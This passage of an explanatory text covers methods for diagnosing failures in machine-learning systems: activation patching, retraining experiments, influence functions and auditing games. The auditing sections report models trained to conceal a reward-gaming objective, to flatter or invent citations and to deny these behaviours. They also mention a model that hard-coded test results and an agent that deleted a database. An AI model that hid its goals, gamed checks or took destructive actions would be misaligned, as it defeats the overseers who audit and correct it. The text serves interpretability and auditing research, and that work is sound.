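The last column matters most for explaining the failure, because past the boundary, shifting the running count had almost no effect in any model. The experiment therefore shows that three models base their answers on the running count while they still count correctly, and that this link weakens when they fail. It does not show why the link weakens. Dai and Fan also tried squeezing the running count back into the range that the models could handle. This changed only Gemma's answers, which then matched the squeezed count instead of the true one.

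Shan and colleagues found a similar gap with different models and distinct records. Their probes read the running count well at the end of each record, but steering along the probe's direction at the last record did not reliably move the answer up or down, though they tried this on only ten prompts per model. They got much larger effects by switching off attention heads, the parallel units that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In one model, Qwen3-8B, switching off the heads that gather information from the records changed the answers by 54.5% of the true count on average, compared with 4.0% for random heads in the same layers.

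### Activation patching, with numbers

Steering depends on the investigator having found the right direction. Activation patching does not require one, because it copies activations from another run of the same model. Usually the investigator copies activations from a successful run into a failing one, a layer or a few tokens at a time, to see which activations correct the answer.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) found a suitable pair of runs, in which Llama-3.2-3B correctly counted ten repetitions of the word "apple" when commas separated them but answered 14 when only spaces did. Before choosing its next token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and it usually chooses the token with the highest score. The scores below are invented for illustration.

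| Run | Score for "10" | Score for "14" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With commas | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| With spaces | 14 | 16 | −2 |
| With spaces, after copying one layer's activations from the run with commas | 16 | 15 | 1 |

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, measure the result of patching with a recovery score. If $\Delta$ is the score of the correct answer minus the average score of its main rivals,

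$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{failing}}}{\Delta_{\text{successful}} - \Delta_{\text{failing}}} = \frac{1 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = 0.6.$$

The patch closed 60% of the gap between the runs, which was enough to change the answer from 14 to 10. A score of 0 would mean the patch had no effect, and a negative score would mean it made the correct answer even less likely.

Recovery scores for different layers can overlap, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that a layer is 60% of the cause. If one layer computes the count and the next two pass it on, patching any of them may give a high score, and the three scores can add up to far more than 1. The score also depends on where the patch is applied. The output depends only on the last layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, so copying all of those always gives a score of 1, whatever caused the failure.

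Dai and Fan ran this test. As expected, copying the whole last-layer state changed the answer's first token to match the other run in every trial. Copying only the readable count had no effect. They found the same pattern when a model just had to repeat a number from the prompt, so the last layer seems to have a general channel for writing numbers that has little to do with counting.

The researchers learned more from a patch further from the output. Suppose a model reads one row of 30 items and another of 20. The researchers copy the activations for the last eight items of the shorter row into the same places in the longer one, from an early layer upwards, and then add five new items to the longer row. The model should answer 25 if it continues from the copied activations, or 35 if it works from the text, which the patch leaves unchanged.

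The answer matched the copied activations exactly in 10 of 13 test cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Copying a row's own activations back into it changed nothing in gpt-oss-20b or Gemma. These results are good evidence that the last few items hold a running count that these models use, though Gemma and gpt-oss-120b failed to match exactly in more than half of their test cases.

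The same patch also had some effect on a task without counting, in which Gemma had to track objects that swapped places. The copied activations moved its answers towards the other history of swaps, although the text stayed the same. When Gemma could reason first, it went back over the written swaps and answered correctly in 38 of 39 cases, but a row of identical letters contains no such record for a model to go back over.

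### The same symptom in different models

All six models lose count abruptly, but they may do so for different reasons. To test this, Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items in square brackets and compared the wrong answers. The table shows results for four of the models on lists of common words, where the researchers also used probes.

| Model | Correct answers | Typical wrong answer | Probe right when the model was wrong |
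|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | A nearby even number | 85% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39% | A nearby even number | 90% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | One of a few mid-sized numbers | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | Too low | 96% |

Qwen correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5% of lists of eleven, often answering 12. A limit on how many items the model can keep track of would not explain this, because the model did much better again on lists of even length. Splitting items into more tokens did not explain it either, because all seven models did better on lists of random letters and digits than on common words, even though the random items used about four times as many tokens. The random items were also easier to tell apart, so this comparison does not rule out every problem with reading the list.

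The probes could usually recover the true count even when the model's answer was wrong. With shuffled counts, they were right only about 7% of the time, so they had not simply fitted noise. This suggests that much of the error arises late in the network, after the count is readable but before the answer is written.

Ait Hou and colleagues then tried to fix the error. Each layer of these models includes a feed-forward block, which processes each token's activations separately. In Qwen, a late feed-forward block seemed to push the answer towards even numbers, so the researchers multiplied its output by −0.5. This fixed 20% of the wrong answers on odd-length lists in Qwen 32B and 25% in the smaller Qwen 14B. In Gemma, which made the same kind of mistake, the equivalent change fixed only 5.5%.

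Even in Qwen, the repair fixed 84 answers and broke 182 across lists of all lengths. In Gemma, steering fixed 28% of the odd-length mistakes but broke 65% of the answers that had been right. These edits may have shifted the models' bias from even to odd numbers without connecting the answer any better to the count.

Asking for a numbered list of the items before the total was a much simpler change, and it worked better. Qwen 32B, Gemma and OLMo were then right at least 97% of the time. Listing the items gave the models another way to reach the right count, but the result does not show what went wrong when they gave the total directly.

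Removing a suspected late fault does not always repair the answer. Venkatesh found that Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for a list of ten repeated words, even though a probe could read the true count in every layer after the initial processing of the words. 8 first became the leading number after the feed-forward block in layer 14, which Venkatesh concludes overwrites the correct count.

But setting the block's output to zero did not change the answer for lists of nine, ten or eleven words. For lists of twelve and fifteen words, it changed the answer from 8 to 16. The block clearly affects the longer lists, but something else must also be able to produce the 8. "Overwrites the correct count" is also too strong. Although the correct count was readable, the leading number before the block was 12 for every list from eight to fifteen words, so the correct count was not on its way to the output.

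In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) proposes that models store the count in a direction of their activations that the output step does not use. The output step scores each token by multiplying the activations by that token's weights. In the models Garcia tested, the count's direction was almost at right angles to the weights for the digits, so changing the activations along it barely changed the digits' scores. But any two unrelated directions among thousands of activations are almost at right angles, and Garcia finds that the measured angles look no different from chance. The measurement is therefore only weak evidence of a fault in the output step.

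Garcia tested the idea by retraining only the weights for the nine digits in Qwen3-8B. The retraining appeared to work when the test compared only those nine digits, with accuracy rising from 13.7% to 60.7%. But when the model could write any token, as it would in use, accuracy fell from 7.2% to 0%.

Garcia had far more success by adding a small set of weights to the attention layers, earlier in the network, and training them on counting problems. Accuracy rose to between 94.5% and 97% in three runs, with the model free to write any token. This suggests that part of the problem arises before the output step, although the training may have taught the model a new way to count instead of fixing the old one.

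### Circuits and partial rules for arithmetic

The methods so far test one place at a time. In circuit tracing, investigators try to follow a computation from input to output and identify the small set of components that carry it out. They can patch each component in turn, keep those with large effects, and work out what each contributes. They can also replace parts of the network with sparse features and calculate how strongly each feature affects later ones. The second approach produces a diagram of possible routes, which they still have to test by changing the network itself.

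Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used patching to find the circuit for short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" in four language models. To check that the circuit was sufficient, they replaced the activations of everything outside it with their averages over many problems. They then calculated its faithfulness,

$$F = \frac{N_{\text{circuit}} - N_{\text{none}}}{N_{\text{full}} - N_{\text{none}}}.$$

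Each $N$ is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. $N_{\text{full}}$ is measured on the whole model, $N_{\text{circuit}}$ on the model with only the circuit left working, and $N_{\text{none}}$ on the model with every component averaged. In Llama 3 8B, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.96 on average, so the components outside it added little.

Inside the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues found many neurons (single units in a feed-forward block), each of which responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit. They found no single procedure like the school method of borrowing and carrying. One neuron responded to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. The example below combines that neuron with three invented ones, and all the scores are invented.

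| Pattern | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result is even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

No single pattern picks out 158, but together the patterns give it the highest total. If the last neuron responded weakly to this problem and added only 0.1, 158 would lead 156 by just 0.1. With a margin that narrow, which a calculator does not have, a small influence from elsewhere could produce the wrong answer.

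To test whether the patterns mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and generally fell less on other problems. This is strong evidence that the neurons help produce correct answers. The remaining accuracy is consistent with several patterns supporting each answer.

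The explanation of *wrong* answers is much less secure. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B. The incorrect answers had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer less support in total. This fits the idea of narrow margins, but the difference was small. The researchers had also identified the circuit using only problems that the model got right, so the high faithfulness score applies to correct answers. The models they studied represent numbers up to several hundred as single tokens, and a model that reads one digit at a time might add quite differently.

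### When copied activations repair a sum

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) used the same kind of neurons to study failures directly. A model may get a sum right when it is written in Python code but wrong when it is written in ordinary symbols. The researchers wanted to know whether the model uses different circuits for the two formats or the same circuit with different activations.

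Researchers ranked the neurons in three Llama models by their effect on arithmetic written as symbols, code and word problems, and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. They then found problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failing one. They did this only at the last token of the prompt and only in the later half of the network.

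In the largest model, Llama 3 8B, the transfer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions when it included at least about 50 top-ranked neurons per layer. It corrected 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures, so simply disturbing the network does not explain the corrections.

This result shows that, in the failed sums, the activations of these neurons were enough to determine whether the answer was right. The rest of the network could also write the correct answer once it received those activations, even though the prompt was still in the format that had caused trouble. The fault is therefore very unlikely to lie entirely after these neurons.

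Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit and not from separate circuits. That is reasonable for the final part of the calculation, but the copied activations came from a successful run that had already worked out the sum, so they may have contained the answer. The most common kinds of shared neuron for addition responded more often to features of the result, such as its digits or range, than to features of the numbers being added. Copying the activations of neurons that together indicate "the result is 158" would correct the output without fixing the calculation.

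The transfer also doesn't show why the activations were wrong. The model may have misread a number in the unfamiliar format, attention heads may have failed to bring both numbers to the last token, or the neurons may have received the right numbers and responded too weakly. The same transfer could correct the shared neurons' state in all three cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to patch in activations from the successful run at earlier points, such as the tokens of the two numbers and the attention heads that carry them forward, and find the earliest point where this repairs the answer.

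## Retraining experiments and tracing failures to training data

Patching can locate the part of a network where a sum goes wrong, but it cannot show what in training caused the error. To find out, an investigator can change one thing in training, retrain the system from scratch, and see whether the failure goes away.

Suppose the court's firm suspects that 30 reopened cases were too few for its file-deleting agent to learn from. It could train a new agent on 3,000 reopened cases. But the new agent would then train on 2,970 more files than the old one, so the firm also needs a control agent that gets 2,970 extra files of the usual kinds. It should test both agents on reopened cases that neither has trained on, and repeat the whole comparison several times because two training runs can differ by chance.

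### Same test score, different behaviour

Training normally starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines both. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that systems trained from different seeds can get nearly the same test scores but behave very differently on other inputs. Developers often treat the seed as unimportant because the test scores tend to be so close.

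They first illustrate the problem with an epidemic. If each infected person passes the disease to $\beta$ people a day and stays infectious for $D$ days, early cases grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$. This rate is 0.1 per day if $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$, and also if $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$, so both pairs of values fit the early case counts equally well. But in a city of a million people, the first pair predicts a peak of about 15,000 people infected at once, and the second predicts 150,000. A program that fits the early data will return one pair or the other depending on its starting guess.

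The general definition uses the average error of a predictor $f$ on data from the training distribution $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right],$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one example. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors for which $R_P$ is about equally low.

A standard test cannot tell these predictors apart, because the held-out examples also come from $P$. The test score therefore estimates $R_P$, which the predictors share, and a larger test only estimates it more precisely. If one file in 100,000 is a reopened case, an agent that gets every reopened case wrong scores at most 0.001 percentage points below an otherwise identical agent that gets them all right.

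D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They tested the copies on ordinary photographs and on badly degraded ones.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
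| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies differed over twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its score on degraded ones.

In the second example, the researchers made 100 versions of the language model BERT that rated how similar two sentences were. Every version's ratings correlated closely with people's, at 0.87 to 0.90. They then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other jobs. Across versions, the correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Versions that relied heavily on gender were hardly any better at the task, so the training data did not force a model to learn this shortcut.

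Retraining a model with new random seeds can help diagnose a failure. If some copies fail and others don't, the training data fit both kinds of model. If every copy fails, the data may reward a shortcut that causes the failure. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so a classifier that ignored them would have scored worse. But the inference from every copy failing is less secure, because training may produce the same kind of model every time even when the data fit others equally well.

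### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

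Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: in a new situation, an agent remains capable but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The reward itself was correct, unlike the goals that leave something out. To make "pursues a goal" precise, they compare two probabilities for the agent's path $\tau$. One assumes that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other that it is a mechanism without one. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and, on average,

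$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

They could calculate this only in a tiny grid world, so for CoinRun the claim rests on watching what the agents did.

The number of coins collected would have been a poor guide to whether the agent was seeking them. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent therefore probably collected most of these coins only because they were on its path.

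Langosco and colleagues tested whether the coin's fixed position caused the failure by training several agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of the training levels. Random placement in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The reward and the training method stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the lack of variety in the coin's position was a cause.

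The new training levels did not have to include every coin position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere. A similar change worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner, then trained other mice with the cheese spread over larger and larger areas around that corner. The mice kept heading for the corner unless the area was quite large. The amount of variety that fixes one task is therefore a poor guide to how much another will need.

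Retraining showed that the agents had learned the wrong goal, but "move right" and "go to the wall at the end" would both explain the results. To distinguish between the two, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which fits "move right".

The experiment does not explain why the agents learned to move right rather than to get the coin, since training levels with the coin always on the right fit both goals equally well. Langosco and colleagues suggest that moving right is easier to learn. The agents behaved this way across several random seeds, so a developer who only compared seeds would have had no warning that the training levels fit both goals.

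### Four barriers in a small adding machine

Very small models take little compute to retrain, so researchers can use retraining to separate several causes of the same failure. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) trained tiny language models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums include every combination of two digits and a carry that can occur in a column, so they cover all the rules needed for longer sums. The models still got almost every three-digit sum wrong.

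Shintani then added different kinds of training examples, one stage at a time, and found four barriers:

1. **Layout.** The model could add 49 and 07 but not 049 and 007. Training on the same small sums with an extra zero helped, though accuracy in the original format fell from 92% to 59%.
2. **The hundreds digit.** In a sum of two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit is always 0 or 1 and shows only whether the tens column carried. The model went on treating it as a carry signal in longer sums. Examples aimed at this mistake largely corrected it.
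3. **Joining the digits.** The model now often got the top two digits right and the lower ones wrong. Examples of the lower digits alone helped a little, and examples that tied them to the correct upper digits helped much more.
4. **The tens digit.** Most of the remaining errors were here. The digit tended to be too low when the tens column did not carry and too high when it did, and examples aimed at this pattern reduced the errors.

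| Barrier | Sums tested | What had to be right | Without the new examples | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0 to 99, with an extra zero | Whole answer | 0.1% | 44% |
| Hundreds digit | Three digits, no carry into the hundreds | Top two digits | 0.1% | 69% |
| Joining the digits | Three digits, no carry into the hundreds | Whole answer | 31% | 54% |
| Tens digit | Three digits, carry into the thousands | Whole answer | 66% | 82% |

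In the second and third rows, the comparison model got the same amount of extra training data, so the benefit came from the content of the new examples. The last row comes from a somewhat larger model.

For the hundreds digit, the new examples raised accuracy on the top two digits to 69%, but accuracy on the whole answer rose only to 3% because the lower digits were still wrong. An investigator who checked only the whole answer would have wrongly concluded that the carry signal was not a cause. When any one of several faults can make the answer wrong, an investigator needs a separate measure for each fault.

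### Spaces that made multiplication learnable

Sometimes the format of the training data matters more than which examples it contains. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small models to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any working. With the digits run together, the model got 1% of answers right. With a space between digits, three models got 89%, 80% and 78%.

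The spaces fixed the model's errors in the middle digits of the answer, which depend on the most columns and the largest carries. Without spaces, the model never learned these digits, even in a run twice as long. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model predicts each token from its activations at the previous token. If that token is a digit, the same activations have to both represent that digit and compute the next one, whereas a space leaves them free for the calculation.

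Activation patching gives this idea some support. For one middle digit, the researchers replaced the activations at the space just before it with those from a problem with a different carry. When they did this after the fifth of the model's six layers, the digit changed to match the new carry in 84% of cases. So the model uses the space to hold the carry, or at least the column total that includes it.

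The spaces may help because they leave a free place for the carry, or because they give the model more steps in which to compute. Satariyan and colleagues have not yet tested the two explanations separately. Singh and Strouse ran a control of this kind for commas in sums and found that extra tokens alone did not help. The result without spaces also comes from a single training run, which is not enough to measure how much the result varies, although a gap of nearly 80 points is very unlikely to be chance.

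### Estimating influence without retraining

All of these experiments began with a suspected cause. Without one, an investigator cannot check millions of training examples by retraining the model without each in turn. Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate what would happen if each example were missing. Koh and Liang adapted them from statistics to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

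Let $f$ be a measure of the behaviour in question, such as a model's confidence in a wrong answer. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained weights, and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ the weights that training would have produced without example $i$. With $N$ training examples, the estimate is

$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i.$$

The formula has three parts:

- $g_i$ lists how much the error on example $i$ would change if each weight increased slightly.
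- $H$ describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights move.
- $q$ lists how much the behaviour $f$ would change if each weight increased slightly.

At the end of training, the pulls of all the examples on the weights should balance. Removing example $i$ takes away its pull, $g_i/N$, and the weights shift until the remaining pulls balance again. Multiplying $g_i/N$ by $H^{-1}$ gives this shift, which is small in directions where the error curves sharply. Multiplying the shift by $q$ gives the effect of the removal on the behaviour. If the result is negative, the example was making the wrong answer more likely.

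Suppose a model has one weight and predicts the average of its training data, which is ten numbers that average 5 and include two 14s. With squared error, the standard influence-function formula estimates that removing one 14 will change the prediction by $(5-14)/10 = -0.9$. The true change is −1, because the other nine numbers average 4. For both 14s, adding the two estimates gives −1.8, but the true change is −2.25. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that the standard method's approximation treats a group's effect as the sum of its members' individual effects, so it misses how the examples interact.

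Neural networks add further problems. As Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence*, developers rarely train a network until the pulls balance exactly, and $H$ may not have a usable inverse. $H$ also has a row and a column for every weight, so for a large model it is too big to compute and researchers have to approximate it.

### Checking the estimates by removing the data

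Researchers can test an estimate of how removing training data would change a model's errors by removing the data, retraining, and comparing the result with the estimate. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) did this in *MAGIC* by removing random 1% portions of the training data. For an image classifier, the correlation between the predicted and actual errors was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

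Their method works backwards through the training run and calculates exactly how each example's weight affected the result. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) estimates that this takes about as much computation as training itself for each behaviour studied, though one calculation then covers every possible removal of examples. The training process must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard ones do not. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the starting weights and the order of examples fixed, so their result shows how one particular model would have changed. That is often what an accident investigator wants to know, but a different seed might give a different answer.

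Methods that use only the finished model need less compute but are much less accurate. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, removed 50 single examples from a small training set and retrained GPT-2 small with 50 different seeds. The correlation between their estimates and the measured effects was about 0.40. Repeated retraining was not feasible for models with 7 and 70 billion weights, so they checked whether one extra training step on the top-ranked examples made the model's answer more likely, and had another AI model rate how relevant the top-ranked example was. Neither check is strong evidence of what would have happened without the data.

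Influence estimates that are unreliable for single examples can still pick out a useful group. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied how small language models learn 15 kinds of grammar. For each kind, they set aside the sentences that directly showed the pattern, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained. For all 15 kinds in all five models, accuracy fell further than after removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, with a median extra drop of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences chosen for a different kind of grammar lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the method had not simply found sentences that help with every kind.

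Investigators may still struggle to see why the top-ranked examples matter. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without the sentences that contained a particular pattern or fact, then checked how many of the ten top-ranked sentences came from that set. The share reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but never exceeded 35% for facts. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, most of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Some of these may be real indirect evidence, like the sentences Dai and colleagues removed. Others seem to have ranked highly because the scoring method favoured very short fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

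A more basic limitation of influence functions is that they can score only examples in the training data, while the cause of a failure may be something missing from it. In CoinRun, removing any one level would have changed almost nothing, because thousands of others also had the coin on the right. No single level was the cause, though a list of influential levels might have helped someone notice that the coin's position never varied.

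### From small systems to large ones

Retraining provides some of the strongest evidence about training causes, but mostly in systems far smaller than the ones people use, because developers are unlikely to train fifty copies of a leading language model to explain one failure. A cheaper option is to train the existing model further on new examples. If the failure disappears, the developer has found a repair, but a lack of such examples may not have caused the failure. The evidence is stronger if the developer can also produce the failure by training without those examples, as Langosco and colleagues did by keeping the coin in one place.

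A repair also needs testing on new variants of the failure, since KataGo's retraining protected it against some rings and not others.

Some findings do hold in larger systems. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image experiment with a bigger model first trained on about 300 million images, and its copies still varied roughly twenty times as much on images with changed contrast as on ordinary ones. Shintani's third barrier responded to the same examples in a two-layer model as in a one-layer model, although that is a very small increase in size.

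Other findings change with scale. Sindlinger and colleagues found that, for sentences like "The boy hurt himself", the top-ranked examples in models trained on more text were less likely to contain the same pattern and more likely to be related sentences such as "The boy hurt his knee". A developer who traces a failure to certain examples in a small model should therefore repeat the experiment at several sizes before changing how a large one is trained.

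## Tests of whether internal diagnoses are right and useful

Developers can rarely afford to retrain a leading language model to check a diagnosis, so they would like to rely on evidence from inside the network. Researchers have tested this evidence by planting a cause for investigators to find, trying to repair errors with internal methods, and applying those methods to an agent on real websites. The methods sometimes helped, but simpler ones often did as well or better, and the most successful repair left much of the failure unexplained.

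### Finding a planted cause

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, and other people try to find the flaw without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of gaming its reward and then trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. But one model and four teams are too few to show which tools helped the teams succeed, and no team can audit the same model twice, because it would already know the flaw.

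Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start each test afresh. They trained copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. They then trained every copy not to confess to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models.

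The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| Auditor's extra tool | Looks inside the network? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
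| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, it continues a reply whose opening words someone else chose. These tools helped only when a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for them. When the auditor wrote its own prompts, it did no better than with chat alone.

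The five internal tools had mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. In one of their better cases, the auditor found a planted scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with text completion.

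Text completion did best on models trained on documents, with a success rate of 86.6% on the easiest of these models. Such a model may well continue a text by writing more of what it trained on, so the auditor can nearly see the training data. That advantage would probably disappear if no document described the flaw.

An auditor can also have the right evidence and fail to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Steering towards honesty did harm, because the steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour and the auditor followed these false leads. A confession is therefore weak evidence, even when researchers get it by changing the model's activations.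 The apology from the agent that deleted PocketOS's database is similarly weak evidence.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger auditor might use the same tools better. The comparison also covers only flaws that researchers deliberately trained into a model, which may be unusually easy to detect from its internals.

### Causes that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied mistakes that models make on their own. In one example, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum, which multiplies its first input by a random fraction, rounds down, and adds its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanations usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

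The script called the two inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers' software renamed them "a" and "b", the number of replies containing the mistake fell from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30. This is good evidence that the names caused the mistake, and the experiment did not require examining the network's internals. An AI agent ran 5 to 15 such experiments on each surprising behaviour, and each investigation cost one or two dollars.

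Karvonen and colleagues then used the results to test tools for examining a model's internals. They gave another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. In some trials, Opus could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two newer tools that describe activations in ordinary language. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with two other AI models as predictors, and after another model spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

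The tools usually showed both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change, but almost never connected them. For one of the language-based tools, the output included an explicit cause for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. Opus had to guess the connection from the feature and the behaviour appearing near each other, and it could often guess the connection from the transcript alone.

This may also explain why planted flaws are easier to find. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active inside the network but absent from the conversation, and that concept may well be the secret. In the randomNum case, "max" and "min" were already in the prompt, so finding them in the activations added no information.

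Success at finding planted flaws is therefore limited evidence that a tool will explain real ones, but failure is more informative. The court's firm could deliberately train a copy of its file-deleting agent to ignore reopened cases, then ask investigators who don't know this to use the tool to find the fault. If the tool can't help them find it, the firm has little reason to trust the tool to explain an accident.

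Karvonen and colleagues did not let Opus steer the model or patch its activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment Opus was supposed to predict. The result therefore applies only to tools that read activations. It also concerns failures that an investigator can explain by editing the prompt. Internal tools would be most valuable where no such edit exists, such as when a developer wants to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

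Defenders of these tools often reply that they are mainly useful for suggesting explanations, which researchers can then test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases and found that Opus could guess each explanation from a description of the behaviour. In one, a model answered English prompts in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The finding weakens the case for using the tools to suggest explanations, but four cases are very few, and the tools might still help investigators choose among many plausible guesses.

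The same project tested whether a model has special knowledge of its own behaviour. The researchers trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own replies, and also trained each to predict the other's replies using the same data. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. This is another reason to give an agent's account of its own mistake no more weight than an outsider's guess.

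### Repairing missed emergencies

An incomplete diagnosis is still useful if it allows a repair. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to repair models that overlooked medical hazards. They used 400 patient messages and case descriptions, half written by a physician and half from real patients. Physicians judged that 144 of these contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction or a child's overdose. Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144, and Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65.

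Steerling-8B is an unusual model whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts, which an investigator can turn up or down. The researchers changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they set the strength of 20 hazard-related features from a sparse autoencoder and, separately, steered along two directions computed from the activations. The table gives the best result for each method and for changing random concepts in Steerling.

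| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling: random concepts | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen: sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 22 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen: steering at layer 23 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

On Steerling, changing the hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones, so any corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. The concepts also had very little influence to begin with, since 99.92% of their values were below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

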